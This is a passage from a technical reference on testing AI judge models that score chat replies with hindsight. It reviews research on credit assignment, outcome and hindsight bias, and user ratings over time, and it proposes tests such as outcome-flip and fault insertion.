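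Mesnard and colleagues extended the idea to luck that nobody has labelled in advance. In their example, Alice is learning football and plays badly in a game with strangers, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. Alice didn't know how good Megan was, so she could only guess beforehand that the team had an even chance. Measured against that guess, the win looks like a success for Alice, and she would learn to repeat her mistakes. After the game she knows Megan's skill, and the expected result given that skill is close to a win, so Alice's own play gets very little credit.

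The ordinary method credits an action with G − V(x), where G is the reward that followed and V(x) is the reward expected beforehand in situation x. The hindsight version uses G − V(x, φ), where φ summarizes what became known later. Mesnard and colleagues prove that this introduces no bias if φ is independent of the action given x, and that the credit then varies no more than under the ordinary method and often less. Megan's skill meets the condition because nothing Alice did in the game could change it.

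For a hindsight judge, the condition gives a useful way to sort the later evidence. A storm or an outage can go into the baseline, since the reply didn't cause it. A complaint can't, and neither can the assistant's next message, because both depend partly on the reply. (A page of the timetable bears on whether the reply was correct, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of luck.)

Mesnard and colleagues also showed what happens when the condition fails. Their agent saw a number between −10 and 10 and had to match it. Closer choices earned a higher reward, but the reward also included random noise. The agent then received feedback that mixed information about the number, its choice and the noise. If the baseline had used all of this feedback, it would have predicted the reward completely and left no credit or blame for any choice. The paper compares this to learned helplessness, since the agent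 would treat every result as chance.

To prevent this, they trained the summary φ so that a second network could not predict from it which action the agent had taken. The ordinary method performed much worse as they added noise, while theirs was mostly unaffected. With very little noise, their method lost some performance because φ still contained traces of the agent's choice and the agent attributed some of its own errors to chance. A judge that tries hard to allow for luck could likewise excuse real faults.

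Other researchers work backwards from the result. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) estimates how relevant an earlier action was to an outcome that has already occurred. Li and colleagues tested several such methods in a small artificial environment where the first action leads to one of two branches. On one branch the last action determines the reward, and on the other a coin flip does. They report that none of the prominent earlier methods assigned credit correctly throughout, but that their own did. It replaces actions in a recorded run and simulates what would have followed, keeping whatever the change did not affect. Li and colleagues designed both the test and the method that passed it. The method also relies on a simulator that can produce the alternative outcomes, and no such simulator exists for what a person does after reading advice.

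### What a judge does when it can see the later steps

The later turns of a conversation fail the independence condition because the reply helped produce them. In an August 2026 study, He and colleagues tested how a judge behaves when it can see this kind of evidence, though they studied coding agents working through many steps rather than chat.

Each agent received a description of a software problem and a copy of the code, and had to find the files that needed changing. The correct files were those that a reference solution had changed. The study covers 499 of these runs, and the judge experiment used 70 of them, from ten software projects. The agent had failed in 19 of the 70.

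He et al. had the same judge model, with the same instructions, pick out one step in each run under two conditions. In one, it saw every step and the final result. In the other, it saw only the first 60% of the steps and no result.

The chosen step was on average 21% of the way through the run when only the early steps were visible, and 75% when the whole run was visible. The average shift was 0.537 of the run's length (95% confidence interval 0.459 to 0.610). The choice moved later in 59 of the 70 runs, stayed the same in 10 and moved earlier in one. The researchers had predicted a later shift before running the experiment, but expected only 0.15 to 0.30. Three judge models tried on 23 of the runs all showed the effect, with shifts of 0.39 to 0.53.

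When the judge could see everything, it chose a step that opened or revealed one of the correct files in 90.0% of runs, although such steps made up only 41.3% of the total. Among these relevant steps, it tended to choose late ones. A simple rule that always picks the last relevant step exactly matched the judge's choice in 24% of runs, compared with 5% for a random pick.

He and colleagues interpret the shift causally. In their account, estimating a step's effect means comparing it with an alternative, given only what came before. Later steps and the final result are consequences of that step, so a judge that takes them into account is estimating something else, and they predict that it will move blame towards the end. They conclude that a judge with the full record measures how relevant a step looks, not how much it changed the result. In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) give a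 similar caution about their own training method, which compares how likely an agent's action seems with and without the final outcome in view. They describe the resulting weights as "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

The experiment is good evidence that seeing the rest of a run changes the judge's verdict, but weaker evidence that the change is an error. The restricted judge couldn't choose any step from the last 40% of a run because it couldn't see them, so even a perfect judge would show some shift. If the decisive steps were spread evenly through the runs, seeing the full record would move a perfect judge's choice later by about 0.2 on average, with a change in about 40% of runs. The observed shift was much larger and occurred in 84% of runs, so the restriction probably doesn't explain all of it, though it could explain more if decisive steps tend to come late.

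He and colleagues had caught a worse version of this problem in an earlier design, which cut the record just before the step their causal estimate had picked. Fixing the cut at 60% made it independent of the estimate but still limited what the judge could choose. The two conditions also differ in two ways, since the restricted judge lacks both the later steps and the result.

The 90.0% figure also has another possible explanation. The agent's task was to find certain files, so the steps that found them may well have been the ones that mattered. The preference also wasn't clear in every judge. On the 23 shared runs, one of the three judges chose relevant steps 57% of the time, when 44% of all steps were relevant, and that difference could be due to chance.

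He and colleagues tried to determine which verdicts were right by measuring each step's effect directly. They restarted the agent from 190 points in earlier runs and made it take a different step whenever it would otherwise have repeated the original one. This took 1,901 continuations and 12.7 hours. Only 5.3% of the estimated effects were significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Most of the variation in results came from differences between tasks, not between steps. The experiment therefore gave them no reliable way to check the verdicts of either version of the judge.

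The part that applies to chat is the advice to be suspicious of a judge that reads a whole conversation and then names the message at fault. In chat too, earlier assistant messages affect later ones, and a complaint comes closest to the last of them. A hindsight judge that scores one fixed target message can't blame a different message instead. It could still be too lenient on the target because something worse came afterwards, which the experiment doesn't measure.

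The size of the shift doesn't carry over to conversations, because a coding agent's later steps come from the same agent, while half of a conversation comes from a person with their own plans and moods. He and colleagues also controlled the software environment so closely that repeating an action always gave the same output. Their experiment therefore included no unrelated events, such as a storm or an outage, and provides no evidence about whether judges blame replies for them.

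### Five tests for a hindsight judge

An evaluator can test for these errors directly by changing one part of a conversation and checking how the score responds.

| Test | A pass | A failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the later turns | The score changes only when they contain evidence about the reply | It changes just as much when they don't | Published for agents |
| Swap in later turns from another conversation | The score stays near the prefix-only score, or the judge answers SAYS_NOTHING | The score follows the other user's mood | Proposal |
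| Insert an unrelated misfortune after the reply | The score stays the same | The score falls | Proposal, with a published model |
| Insert a known fault into the reply and keep the later turns | The score falls | The original user's thanks protect the faulty reply | Published only with later turns written to fit the fault |
| Continue several replies with a simulated user | The judge prefers the replies that lead to better results | Its preferences are unrelated to the results | Published relatives for agents, proposal for chat judges |

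**Hiding the later turns** from the judge is the easiest test to run. The evaluator collects conversations in which people have already decided whether the later turns reveal anything about the target message, then has the judge score each message with and without those turns. Liu and colleagues ran a version of this test with household agents, and He and colleagues ran one with coding agents. If the judge chooses among messages, it should get the same choices in both conditions, even though it can read further in one of them. Hiding the final result and the later turns separately would show which of them changes the verdict.

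**Swapping the continuation**, which needs more care, means cutting a conversation after the reply being judged and attaching what followed a reply in another conversation. Half of the borrowed continuations should come from pleased users and half from angry ones, and the judge's average score should be the same for both groups.

But if the borrowed message is just "that didn't work", nothing in it shows that it came from elsewhere, and lowering the score is reasonable. The continuation must contain some detail that shows it is about something else, such as a complaint about a hotel refund after a reply about trains. *GroundEval* (2026), which tests agents on records of workplace events, applies a strict version of this rule. It accepts one event as the cause of another only if both carry the same identifier, such as a ticket number, so closeness in time is not enough. Conversations rarely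 have such identifiers. "I missed the interview" doesn't mention the 9:10, so a rule that required a match would exclude this complaint even though it is worth investigating.

A judge whose scores barely depend on any of its input could also pass the swap test, so the evaluator should also change the reply while keeping everything else fixed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with a judge that follows a written scoring guide. It kept the conversation and the guide fixed and reversed the content of the reply, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Ambiguous guides or badly constructed replies may explain some of the failures, but the result is a reason not to assume that a judge's score depends mainly on the reply.

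An evaluator can test for the error in version A of the train example by **inserting a misfortune**. The evaluator takes a reply that experts consider sound and writes three endings: one with no later event, one with an unrelated misfortune whose cause is stated ("the firm cancelled all its interviews today"), and one with unrelated good news. The average score should be the same for all three. A fourth ending should describe a failure that the reply did cause, and its score should be lower. Without this ending, a judge that ignores all later evidence would pass the test.

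In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a judge scores an answer from 0 to 5, either alone or alongside a score that an earlier judge supposedly gave. The judge isn't told that the earlier score is a random number below the pass mark of 4. A judge unaffected by the earlier score should give the same average score in both cases. The same experiment could test a hindsight judge if the random score were replaced with an unrelated later event, such as a cancelled interview.

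**Inserting a fault** tests for the opposite error, in which the judge approves a bad reply because the conversation later went well. The evaluator changes one important detail in a good reply and leaves the user's later messages unchanged. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reversed cause and effect, removed an essential detail, replaced a name with a related one, or inverted a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete a company's inactive user accounts becomes a command to delete every account.

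A model made these changes to answers to 500 difficult questions, producing 2,000 faulty replies. People checked 64 of them and found 92% clearly wrong. The method worked less well for creative writing, where only 59% of 32 altered replies were clearly invalid, so it is better suited to questions with checkable answers.

The same model also wrote user feedback to match each fault, so the experiment did not test whether a judge finds a fault when the later turns stay the same. It does show how often a judge can miss a fault without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise the faulty replies with and without the feedback, then kept the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the fault. Another judge compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. It preferred the corrected one in 80.9% of cases when a small model wrote the revisions, but in only 54.6% when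 a larger model did.

With real user feedback, those figures fell to 54% and 34%. These lower figures are less trustworthy because a model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem. Its decisions agreed well with people's on the artificial faults (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real feedback (0.24).

Keeping the later turns unchanged can make the conversation inconsistent. If the command in the reply now deletes every account and the user still writes "thanks, the old accounts are gone", a judge might reasonably infer that the user ran some other command. The test works better with faults that the user wouldn't have noticed by the end of the conversation, such as a wrong deadline that is still months away.

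**Continuing alternative replies** comes closest to measuring the effect defined at the start of this section. The evaluator prepares several replies to the same prior context, has a language model play the user and respond to each reply several times, and compares the average results with the judge's scores. The simulated user should have the same goal and knowledge in every version and face the same chance events. For example, a storm that stops one train should also stop any other train on that line at that hour. The simulations by Li and colleagues and the restarts by He and colleagues follow similar logic, but in settings where a program can determine what happens next. The failed attempt to measure the effects of 190 steps suggests that a chat version would need many repetitions, especially for replies that differ only slightly.

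Simulated users are also limited to the information in their instructions and training. A simulator that hasn't been given the timetable and treats the nonexistent 9:10 as real will report catching it, and the test will reward the assistant's mistake. A simulator with the same training as the assistant is especially likely to make the same factual errors. Simulated users may also give clearer feedback than real users do. In the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the smaller model fixed 77.9% of problems when it had feedback written for the test, but only 53% when it had feedback from real users. The two sets of problems also differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of realistic feedback.

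Real people also misread advice, follow half of it or leave without replying. A simulator reproduces this behaviour only as well as its designer understands it, so its average results need checking against real conversations before anyone uses them to grade a judge.

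## Testing whether knowing the outcome distorts the verdict

A storm that cancels a train has nothing to do with the assistant's reply, but many bad results do follow from the advice. Suppose a user has to get a form to an office by Friday. Two couriers charge the same price, but one delivers 95% of its packages on time and the other 80%. The assistant gives both figures and recommends the more reliable courier. The user follows the advice, and the form doesn't arrive until Monday.

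The other courier might have met the deadline, so the delay is a consequence of the reply. The recommendation was still right, and a judge of decision quality should score it as highly as if the form had arrived on Thursday.

### Outcome bias in people

Baron and Hershey tested whether knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician chose to operate. On average, the students rated that choice 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

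Each student rated both versions of every case, with other cases in between. Over seven such pairs, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 higher on average. Students rated the success higher in 44% of comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) avoided this problem by showing different versions to different people, and found the effect again with 692 participants.

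The instructions reminded the students to rate the quality of the thinking. When the researchers later asked eight of them whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven had still rated successes higher. Four of the eight said they had not taken outcomes into account, but the ratings of all four had shifted with the outcome, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. A judge model's statement that it ignored the outcome is therefore poor evidence that it did.

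A further experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel, so participants could not suspect the decision maker of knowing more than they did. One man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated a choice lower when the rejected option would have paid more. The courier case would likewise include a better result from the rejected option if the user added that a colleague's parcel, sent with the other courier, had arrived on time.

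### Hindsight bias is a different error

Hindsight bias is a change in how likely an outcome seems to have been once someone knows it happened. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, described an event to people and told them how it had ended. As Baron and Hershey summarize it, participants then estimated what probability people who did not know the ending would give it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities those people actually gave. The effect did not depend on whether the reported ending was likely or even true, and participants were mostly unaware of it.

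Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts, one of them from 2025, and a successful one from 2021 with 890 participants.

In the courier case, a judge with hindsight bias would conclude that the delay had been likely all along, while a judge with outcome bias could accept that the risk was only 5% and still mark the recommendation down because of the delay. Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling participants the probabilities. An evaluator can also give the judge the probabilities, but this doesn't stop the judge from penalizing the bad result directly.

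Some evidence points to hindsight effects in language models. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 replication by Almeida and colleagues in which knowing the outcome affected models' judgements of legal responsibility much more than people's. It also cites a 2026 study of clinical timelines. Neither study tested judges of chat replies.

Earlier work on judge models concentrated on other biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes CoBBLEr, a 2024 benchmark of six cognitive biases, including a tendency to follow the majority, in which about 40% of comparisons showed signs of bias. The paper also lists an error called fallacy oversight, in which a judge overlooks bad reasoning because the final answer is right, as in "3.8 has fewer digits, so 3.8 > 3.11". This resembles outcome bias, but even a prefix-only judge can make the error because the answer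 is part of the reply.

### When a bad result is fair evidence

A lower score after a bad result is not always a bias. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticized research that treated it as one. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they objected that such studies had not shown that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz disputed their logic and replied that researchers could study the habit without deciding whether it was an error. Anyone evaluating a hindsight judge does have to decide, because they need to know how much the outcome should change the score.

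The answer depends on what the judge already knows. Suppose 70% of an assistant's advice on some subject is sound, and bad results follow 10% of the sound advice and 40% of the unsound advice. Out of 1,000 replies, 700 are sound and 70 of those end badly, while 300 are unsound and 120 of those end badly. If the judge knows only that a reply ended badly, the probability that it was sound is

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.07 / 0.19 ≈ 37%.

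A good result raises the probability much less, from 70% to 78%, because good results are common after both kinds of advice. The next table shows the same calculation for other starting probabilities.

| Probability that the advice was sound, before the result | After a bad result | After a good result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 70% | 37% | 78% |
| 95% | 83% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

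The courier recommendation belongs in the last row because the judge has both delivery records and the prices, which are the same. Its verdict should not change after the late delivery, provided its certainty is justified. If a judge's confidence that the 9:10 runs comes from never having seen the timetable, the evening complaint should still be able to change its verdict.

The same calculation shows why the size of the loss is usually irrelevant. A late form that leads to a lost visa is no stronger evidence of bad advice than one that leads to a day's delay, unless bad advice tends to cause the more serious losses. People often ignore this. Baron and Hershey cite a 1966 study in which participants held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. They add that there can be good reasons to punish worse results more heavily, but those reasons do not apply to a rating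 of decision quality.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the 10% and 40% from a sample of replies that experts have graded without seeing the results. These figures can change when conditions change, as the complaint rates did in the payment-site outage.

### What a judge does when it learns the result

In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how a judge's scores change when it learns how a piece of work turned out. Their evidence comes from coding agents, not chat. Each agent received a program with a bug and had to write a test that fails while the bug is present and passes once it is fixed. The study covers 1,255 runs on 158 such tasks.

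Each run had a visible result and a hidden one. For the visible result, the researchers ran the agent's test on the faulty program and recorded whether it failed, as it should. For the hidden result, they ran the test again with the real fix and with an unrelated change, to check that it detected this bug specifically. Neither the agent nor the judge saw the hidden result. Only tests that failed on the faulty program could pass the hidden check, and 208 of those 722 tests did.

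The judge model was Qwen3-32B. It rated the quality of the agent's work on five scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score. They had it score the same runs under four conditions and measured how well the scores predicted the hidden result. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen run that passed the hidden check has a higher score than a randomly chosen run that did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

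| What the judge saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| The agent's run | 0.728 |
| The run and the real fix | 0.744 |
| The run without the output of the agent's tools | 0.718 |
| The run and the visible result | 0.831 |

Showing the judge the visible result raised the AUC by 0.103 (95% confidence interval 0.061 to 0.149). Showing it the real fix or removing the tool output made no clear difference, although the team had expected the fix to be more dangerous to reveal. For a smaller judge that reasoned before scoring, showing the visible result raised the AUC by 0.071.

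Yan and colleagues interpret the gain as "a re-encoding of the verdict", meaning that the judge copied the result into its scores without understanding the agent's work any better. One of their arguments for this is weak. They built a statistical model that predicts the hidden result from the visible result and the cost of the run. Adding the informed judge's scores improved the model's AUC by 0.056, and they argue that real information could not count twice. But adding the scores of the judge that had not seen the result improved it by 0.050, so most of the 0.056 could come from what a judge can learn from the run without seeing the result. In their appendix, they concede that the informed judge's extra contribution could be zero, and they base the claim on the gain of 0.103 alone.

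Other figures in the study support their reading better. A statistical model that combined the visible result with the uninformed judge's scores reached an AUC of 0.820, close to the 0.831 of the judge that saw both. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from a fitted model tested on new software projects and the second from raw scores. Still, the judge seems to have done little with the result that a simple statistical model couldn't do.

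The informed judge made no error, since the visible result does help to predict the hidden one. But an evaluator could easily mistake the improvement for proof that later evidence makes the judge better at grading. If the reference labels depend on how things turned out, a judge that sees the outcome will agree with them more often even if it is no better at assessing the quality of the decisions.

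Comparing cases that share a visible result removes this advantage. Yan and colleagues found 46 pairs of runs in which the same agent attempted the same task and got the same visible result, but only one run passed the hidden check. The uninformed judge scored the run that passed higher in 26 pairs and lower in 9, with 11 ties. The sample is small, but it is evidence that the judge could tell good work from bad without help from the visible result. A similar check for chat would compare good and bad advice that led to equally good outcomes.

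### Holding the decision fixed and varying the luck

Nakayashiki kept a decision fixed and assigned its result, as a test of outcome bias requires. This study also used agents, but it measured their next choice, not a judge's score. It covered 256 invented office tasks, each with two tools that did the same job. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%.

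For each task, Nakayashiki wrote an earlier run in which an agent used either the better or the worse of two tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A language model read the run and wrote a lesson for the future. A new session of the same model then received both tools' records, the result of the last run and one saved note, and chose a tool for the next run.

After the better tool had failed by chance, new sessions whose note was the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. The rate was 0.4% with an irrelevant note and also 0.4% with a lesson from a successful run. These are averages over 11 models, and every session had the same records to check the lesson against.

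Not all of the 11.6% is error. In the half of the records that stated that failures were independent events, the lesson raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by about 4 percentage points. In the other half, it raised the rate by about 18 points, but there a recent failure could have been a sign that something was currently wrong with the tool. The lesson had an effect only alongside a report of the failure. When the last run had succeeded, sessions with the same lesson chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect of mentioning the failure twice.

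Good luck had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, sessions chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. One possible reason, which Nakayashiki did not test, is that the instructions for writing a lesson after a failure presuppose a fault by asking the model to think about why the run failed. A judge prompt that begins by asking what went wrong with a reply could have the same effect, so using the same wording after good and bad results is safer.

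The models also differed widely. When given the lesson from a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Each model wrote its own lessons, so the difference could come from how the models wrote them or how they read them. Either way, a result for one judge model is a poor guide to how another will behave.

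### The outcome-flip test

The same design can test a hindsight judge directly. The evaluator writes a conversation in which the advice has known odds, then two endings that differ only in the result. In one, the form arrives on Thursday, and in the other it arrives on Monday. The judge scores the same reply with each ending, in separate sessions so that it can't remember its earlier score. The outcome effect is the average of

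s(x, y, good result) − s(x, y, bad result)

over many conversations. The misfortunes in the insertion test described earlier had no connection with the reply, whereas both results here follow from the advice.

Researchers have to write the endings or assign them at random. In real conversations, bad advice leads to bad results more often than good advice does, so comparing logged successes with logged failures would mix the judge's bias with real differences in the quality of the advice.

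A prefix-only score for the same reply splits the difference into extra credit for good luck and a penalty for bad luck. In an invented example, the judge gives the courier recommendation 8.0 when it sees no result, 8.3 when the form arrives on time and 6.5 when it arrives late. The outcome effect is 1.8 points, made up of 0.3 in extra credit and a 1.5 penalty. If the evaluator sends the judge only conversations that contain a complaint, the penalty applies to all of them and no extra credit offsets it. Scoring each version twice would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation between runs.

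As with the inserted misfortunes, the evaluator also needs versions that catch a judge which ignores later evidence.

| Version | What the judge knows | Correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | Both couriers' records, which the reply states correctly | High after either result |
| Missing records | Only that the assistant recommended this courier | Lower after the bad result |
| Checkable mistake | A page, public at the time, showing that the reply had swapped the two couriers' records | Low after either result |

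In the version with missing records, the evaluator can calculate how much a bad outcome should lower the score. If the judge reports the probability that the advice was sound, and the rates are those in the earlier calculation, the correct answers are 78% after a good outcome and 37% after a bad one. The same 41-point gap would be entirely outcome bias if the judge had full information. The version with a checkable mistake tests for the opposite problem, a judge that scores a careless reply too highly because the form happened to arrive on time.

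To separate hindsight bias from outcome bias, the evaluator can ask the judge how likely a delay was when the assistant replied, as well as how good the advice was. The judge estimates the likelihood with the delivery records removed. A higher estimate after a late delivery than after a punctual one suggests hindsight bias, though part of the difference may be legitimate, because a late delivery is weak evidence that the courier is unreliable. With the records restored, any remaining change in the score for the advice is outcome bias. The evaluator could also add endings that vary the size of the loss or report that the other courier arrived on time, since people respond to both.

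There seems to be no published outcome-flip test of judges that score chat replies. Evidence from people and agents makes an effect plausible but gives no basis for guessing its size in a particular judge.

### Telling the judge to ignore the result

The simplest remedy is an instruction to consider only what the assistant could have known. Nakayashiki tried a similar instruction, three sentences asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound before the outcome was known. With it, the rate at which models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. By the study's rule for counting an improvement, it helped three of the six models that had shown a clear effect. A different instruction, which used the same wording after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, reduced the rate to 3.1% and helped five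 of the six. Mistral Large 4 did not clearly improve with either instruction.

No chance result in that study was a sign of a real change in a tool, so the improvement may have a drawback that the experiment couldn't detect, which is that an instruction to discount bad luck might also make a model discount a real warning.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares telling a model to ignore information with withholding it. The paper does not test knowledge of outcomes. Christian and Mazor gave two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also asked for each decision with that information removed, which showed how a model should answer if it followed the instruction perfectly.

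The next table shows how far the models' answers were from this blind answer on average, measured in log-odds of "yes" against "no". A smaller number is better.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Imagine having seen only a version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

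Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. They reduced some of the systematic favouritism towards particular groups, but they also changed the answers in other ways, often making "yes" more likely for everyone. The worst result came from telling the model to answer as if it did not know, which is the closest of these instructions to what evaluators usually ask of a hindsight judge.

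Telling a model to avoid a bias can also make it overcorrect. In a second experiment, the models took sides in 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning. GPT-4.1 normally favoured whichever side the user claimed as their own, but when the prompt told it not to, it favoured the other side. A judge strongly warned against outcome bias might likewise start excusing bad advice whenever it ended badly. Only the versions of the flip test in which the score should fall would reveal this.

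These results may not hold for newer models, and an outcome, unlike race or gender, is sometimes relevant. But the results are a good reason not to rely on the rules in a prompt, including the prompt given earlier in this reference, until a flip test has shown that the rules work.

### Scoring before the result is known

The evaluator can easily withhold the outcome when scoring replies, because they control what each request contains. The judge first scores the reply from the prior context alone and records its reasons. In a second request, the judge also sees the later evidence and can change the score only if it names a fact that the assistant knew or could have found out. "The form arrived late" doesn't qualify, but a page showing that the reply had swapped the couriers' records does.

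Studies of people give two-stage scoring some indirect support. Brown et al. found that when managers evaluated investment decisions, outcomes had less influence on those who had been involved in the decision process. Forming a view before seeing the result may help in the same way. But the influence of outcomes is hard to remove. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2018) found it among professional auditors and could not reduce it when they tried. Two-stage scoring does not seem to have been tested with judge models.

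The closest evidence comes from Christian and Mazor, who showed the models the answer that a copy of themselves had given without the biasing information. This brought the models' answers closer to the blind ones than any of the instructions did. In the disputes, however, GPT-4.1 accepted the blind answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it did not, so a model can still override a blind verdict selectively. Keeping both the blind and revised scores would show whether a hindsight judge does the same, by lowering scores after bad results and leaving them alone after good ones.

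The opposite risk is that the judge sticks to its first score when it should change it. In version B of the train example, a judge without a timetable might first approve the 9:10. The second request includes the timetable, so the judge should then lower the score a lot, but if it mostly defers to its earlier verdict, it may not lower it enough.

The first request can also reveal the result by accident. If the evaluator scores only replies that drew a complaint and the prompt mentions the complaint, the prompt reveals that something went wrong before the judge receives any later evidence. The evaluator can avoid this by including replies that drew no complaint and using the same prompt for all of them.

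### Separating the facts from the result

The judge may lower the score because the form arrived late, then cite some other fact to justify it. An evaluator can check for this by giving a fresh judge the original conversation and the cited fact, but not the result. If the fact was the real reason, the fresh judge should lower its score too.

The whole system can work this way from the start. One model extracts facts from the later evidence that were true and available when the assistant replied. Another model scores the reply using those facts, without being given the outcome. In version B, the extracted fact would be that the day's timetable has no 9:10, and the scoring model's input would leave out the missed interview.

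The extracting model still has the result, which can affect the facts it selects. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants who knew that a physician's decision had ended well gave more weight to the arguments in its favour. The effect did not appear when the patient had made the decision. After a late delivery, an extracting model might report two angry reviews of the courier and leave out the courier's 95% record. To limit this, the evaluator can ask the model the same questions whatever the result, such as what each courier's record was. The evaluator can also run the flip test on the extracted facts as well as on the final scores.

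Removing the result also discards the legitimate evidence in it, such as the evidence behind the fall from 70% to 37%. The evaluator can account for that evidence outside the judge, by combining the judge's blind score with the recorded outcome in a formula fitted to expert labels. The experts have to grade the replies without seeing the results, or the formula will reproduce their outcome bias.

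## Measuring the quality of the labels

Reference labels can come from experts who grade replies without knowing the result, from users' ratings, or from checkable facts. The same judge can do well against one kind of label and badly against another.

### Choosing a reference label

The right label depends on which of the three quantities the judge is meant to measure.

| Source of the label | What it measures | Main weakness |
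|---|---|---|
| An expert who sees only the prior context and the reply | Decision quality | Misses faults that appear only in use |
| An expert who sees everything | Decision quality, if the expert can set the result aside | Outcome bias |
| The user, at once | The reaction | The user hasn't tried the advice yet |
| The user, later | A mixture of reaction and outcome | Luck, memory and hindsight |
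| A fact the assistant could have checked, such as that day's timetable | Part of decision quality | Covers only some of the reply |
| A fact about what happened, such as whether the user arrived | The outcome | Ignores why it happened |

A bad judge can score well if the reference labels measure the wrong thing. In the earlier example of 1,000 train recommendations, fifty named a train that didn't run, and ninety users complained. Suppose those ninety users also gave a thumbs-down, and the evaluator uses the ratings as reference labels. A judge that blames the reply for every complaint matches every label, so its kappa is 1. A judge that flags exactly the fifty nonexistent trains gets only 0.69, so an evaluator who wanted to measure decision quality would pick the worse judge.

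Expert labels can also be wrong. An expert who can't look up the timetable may approve all 1,000 recommendations, so the better judge's fifty correct verdicts count as false alarms. Experts therefore need the sources that the assistant could have used. This makes their labels expensive, though OpenAI has used expert labels for one of its test sets.

An expert who sees everything, including what happened later, can catch faults that appear only when the reply is used. But an expert who reads "I missed the interview" may blame the reply when a storm was the cause, and a judge that reads the same message may do the same. High agreement between them can therefore come from a shared mistake and doesn't rule out outcome bias, so the evaluator still needs the outcome-flip test.

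### How ratings change after use

A user's rating of a conversation can change over time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a browser extension called BITE. When someone used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for one of nine kinds of task, such as travel or homework, a pop-up prompted them to rate the conversation from 1 to 5 on several scales. The extension then watched for an email on the same topic that shared more than half its vocabulary with the conversation. When the person opened one, BITE showed them the conversation and prompted them to rate it again.

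Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and collected both ratings for 71. The second rating came on average 44 hours after the first.

| Rating | Times it rose | Times it fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
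| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

On average, people thought worse of the conversations on every scale, but only the change in trust was significant at the 5% level. This is weak evidence, because if nothing had really changed and the five tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

If the clarity test had treated the 71 pairs of ratings as independent, 29 falls and no rises would have given a p-value far below 0.001. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't state the unit of analysis, but the tests probably compared one average per participant, because the usual approximation gives a p-value of 0.068 when four numbers change and all four fall. Averaging is sensible because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, but it leaves at most eight data points.

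An email on the same topic doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice, and the 111 conversations without a second rating may have gone differently. A first rating near 5 also has more room to fall than to rise. Answering repeated surveys may also have made people more critical, and one participant said it had made them more aware of how readily the assistant agreed with them. The study didn't measure whether the advice was right, and hindsight bias may have affected the later ratings, so even a reliable drop in trust wouldn't show that those ratings were more accurate than the first ones.

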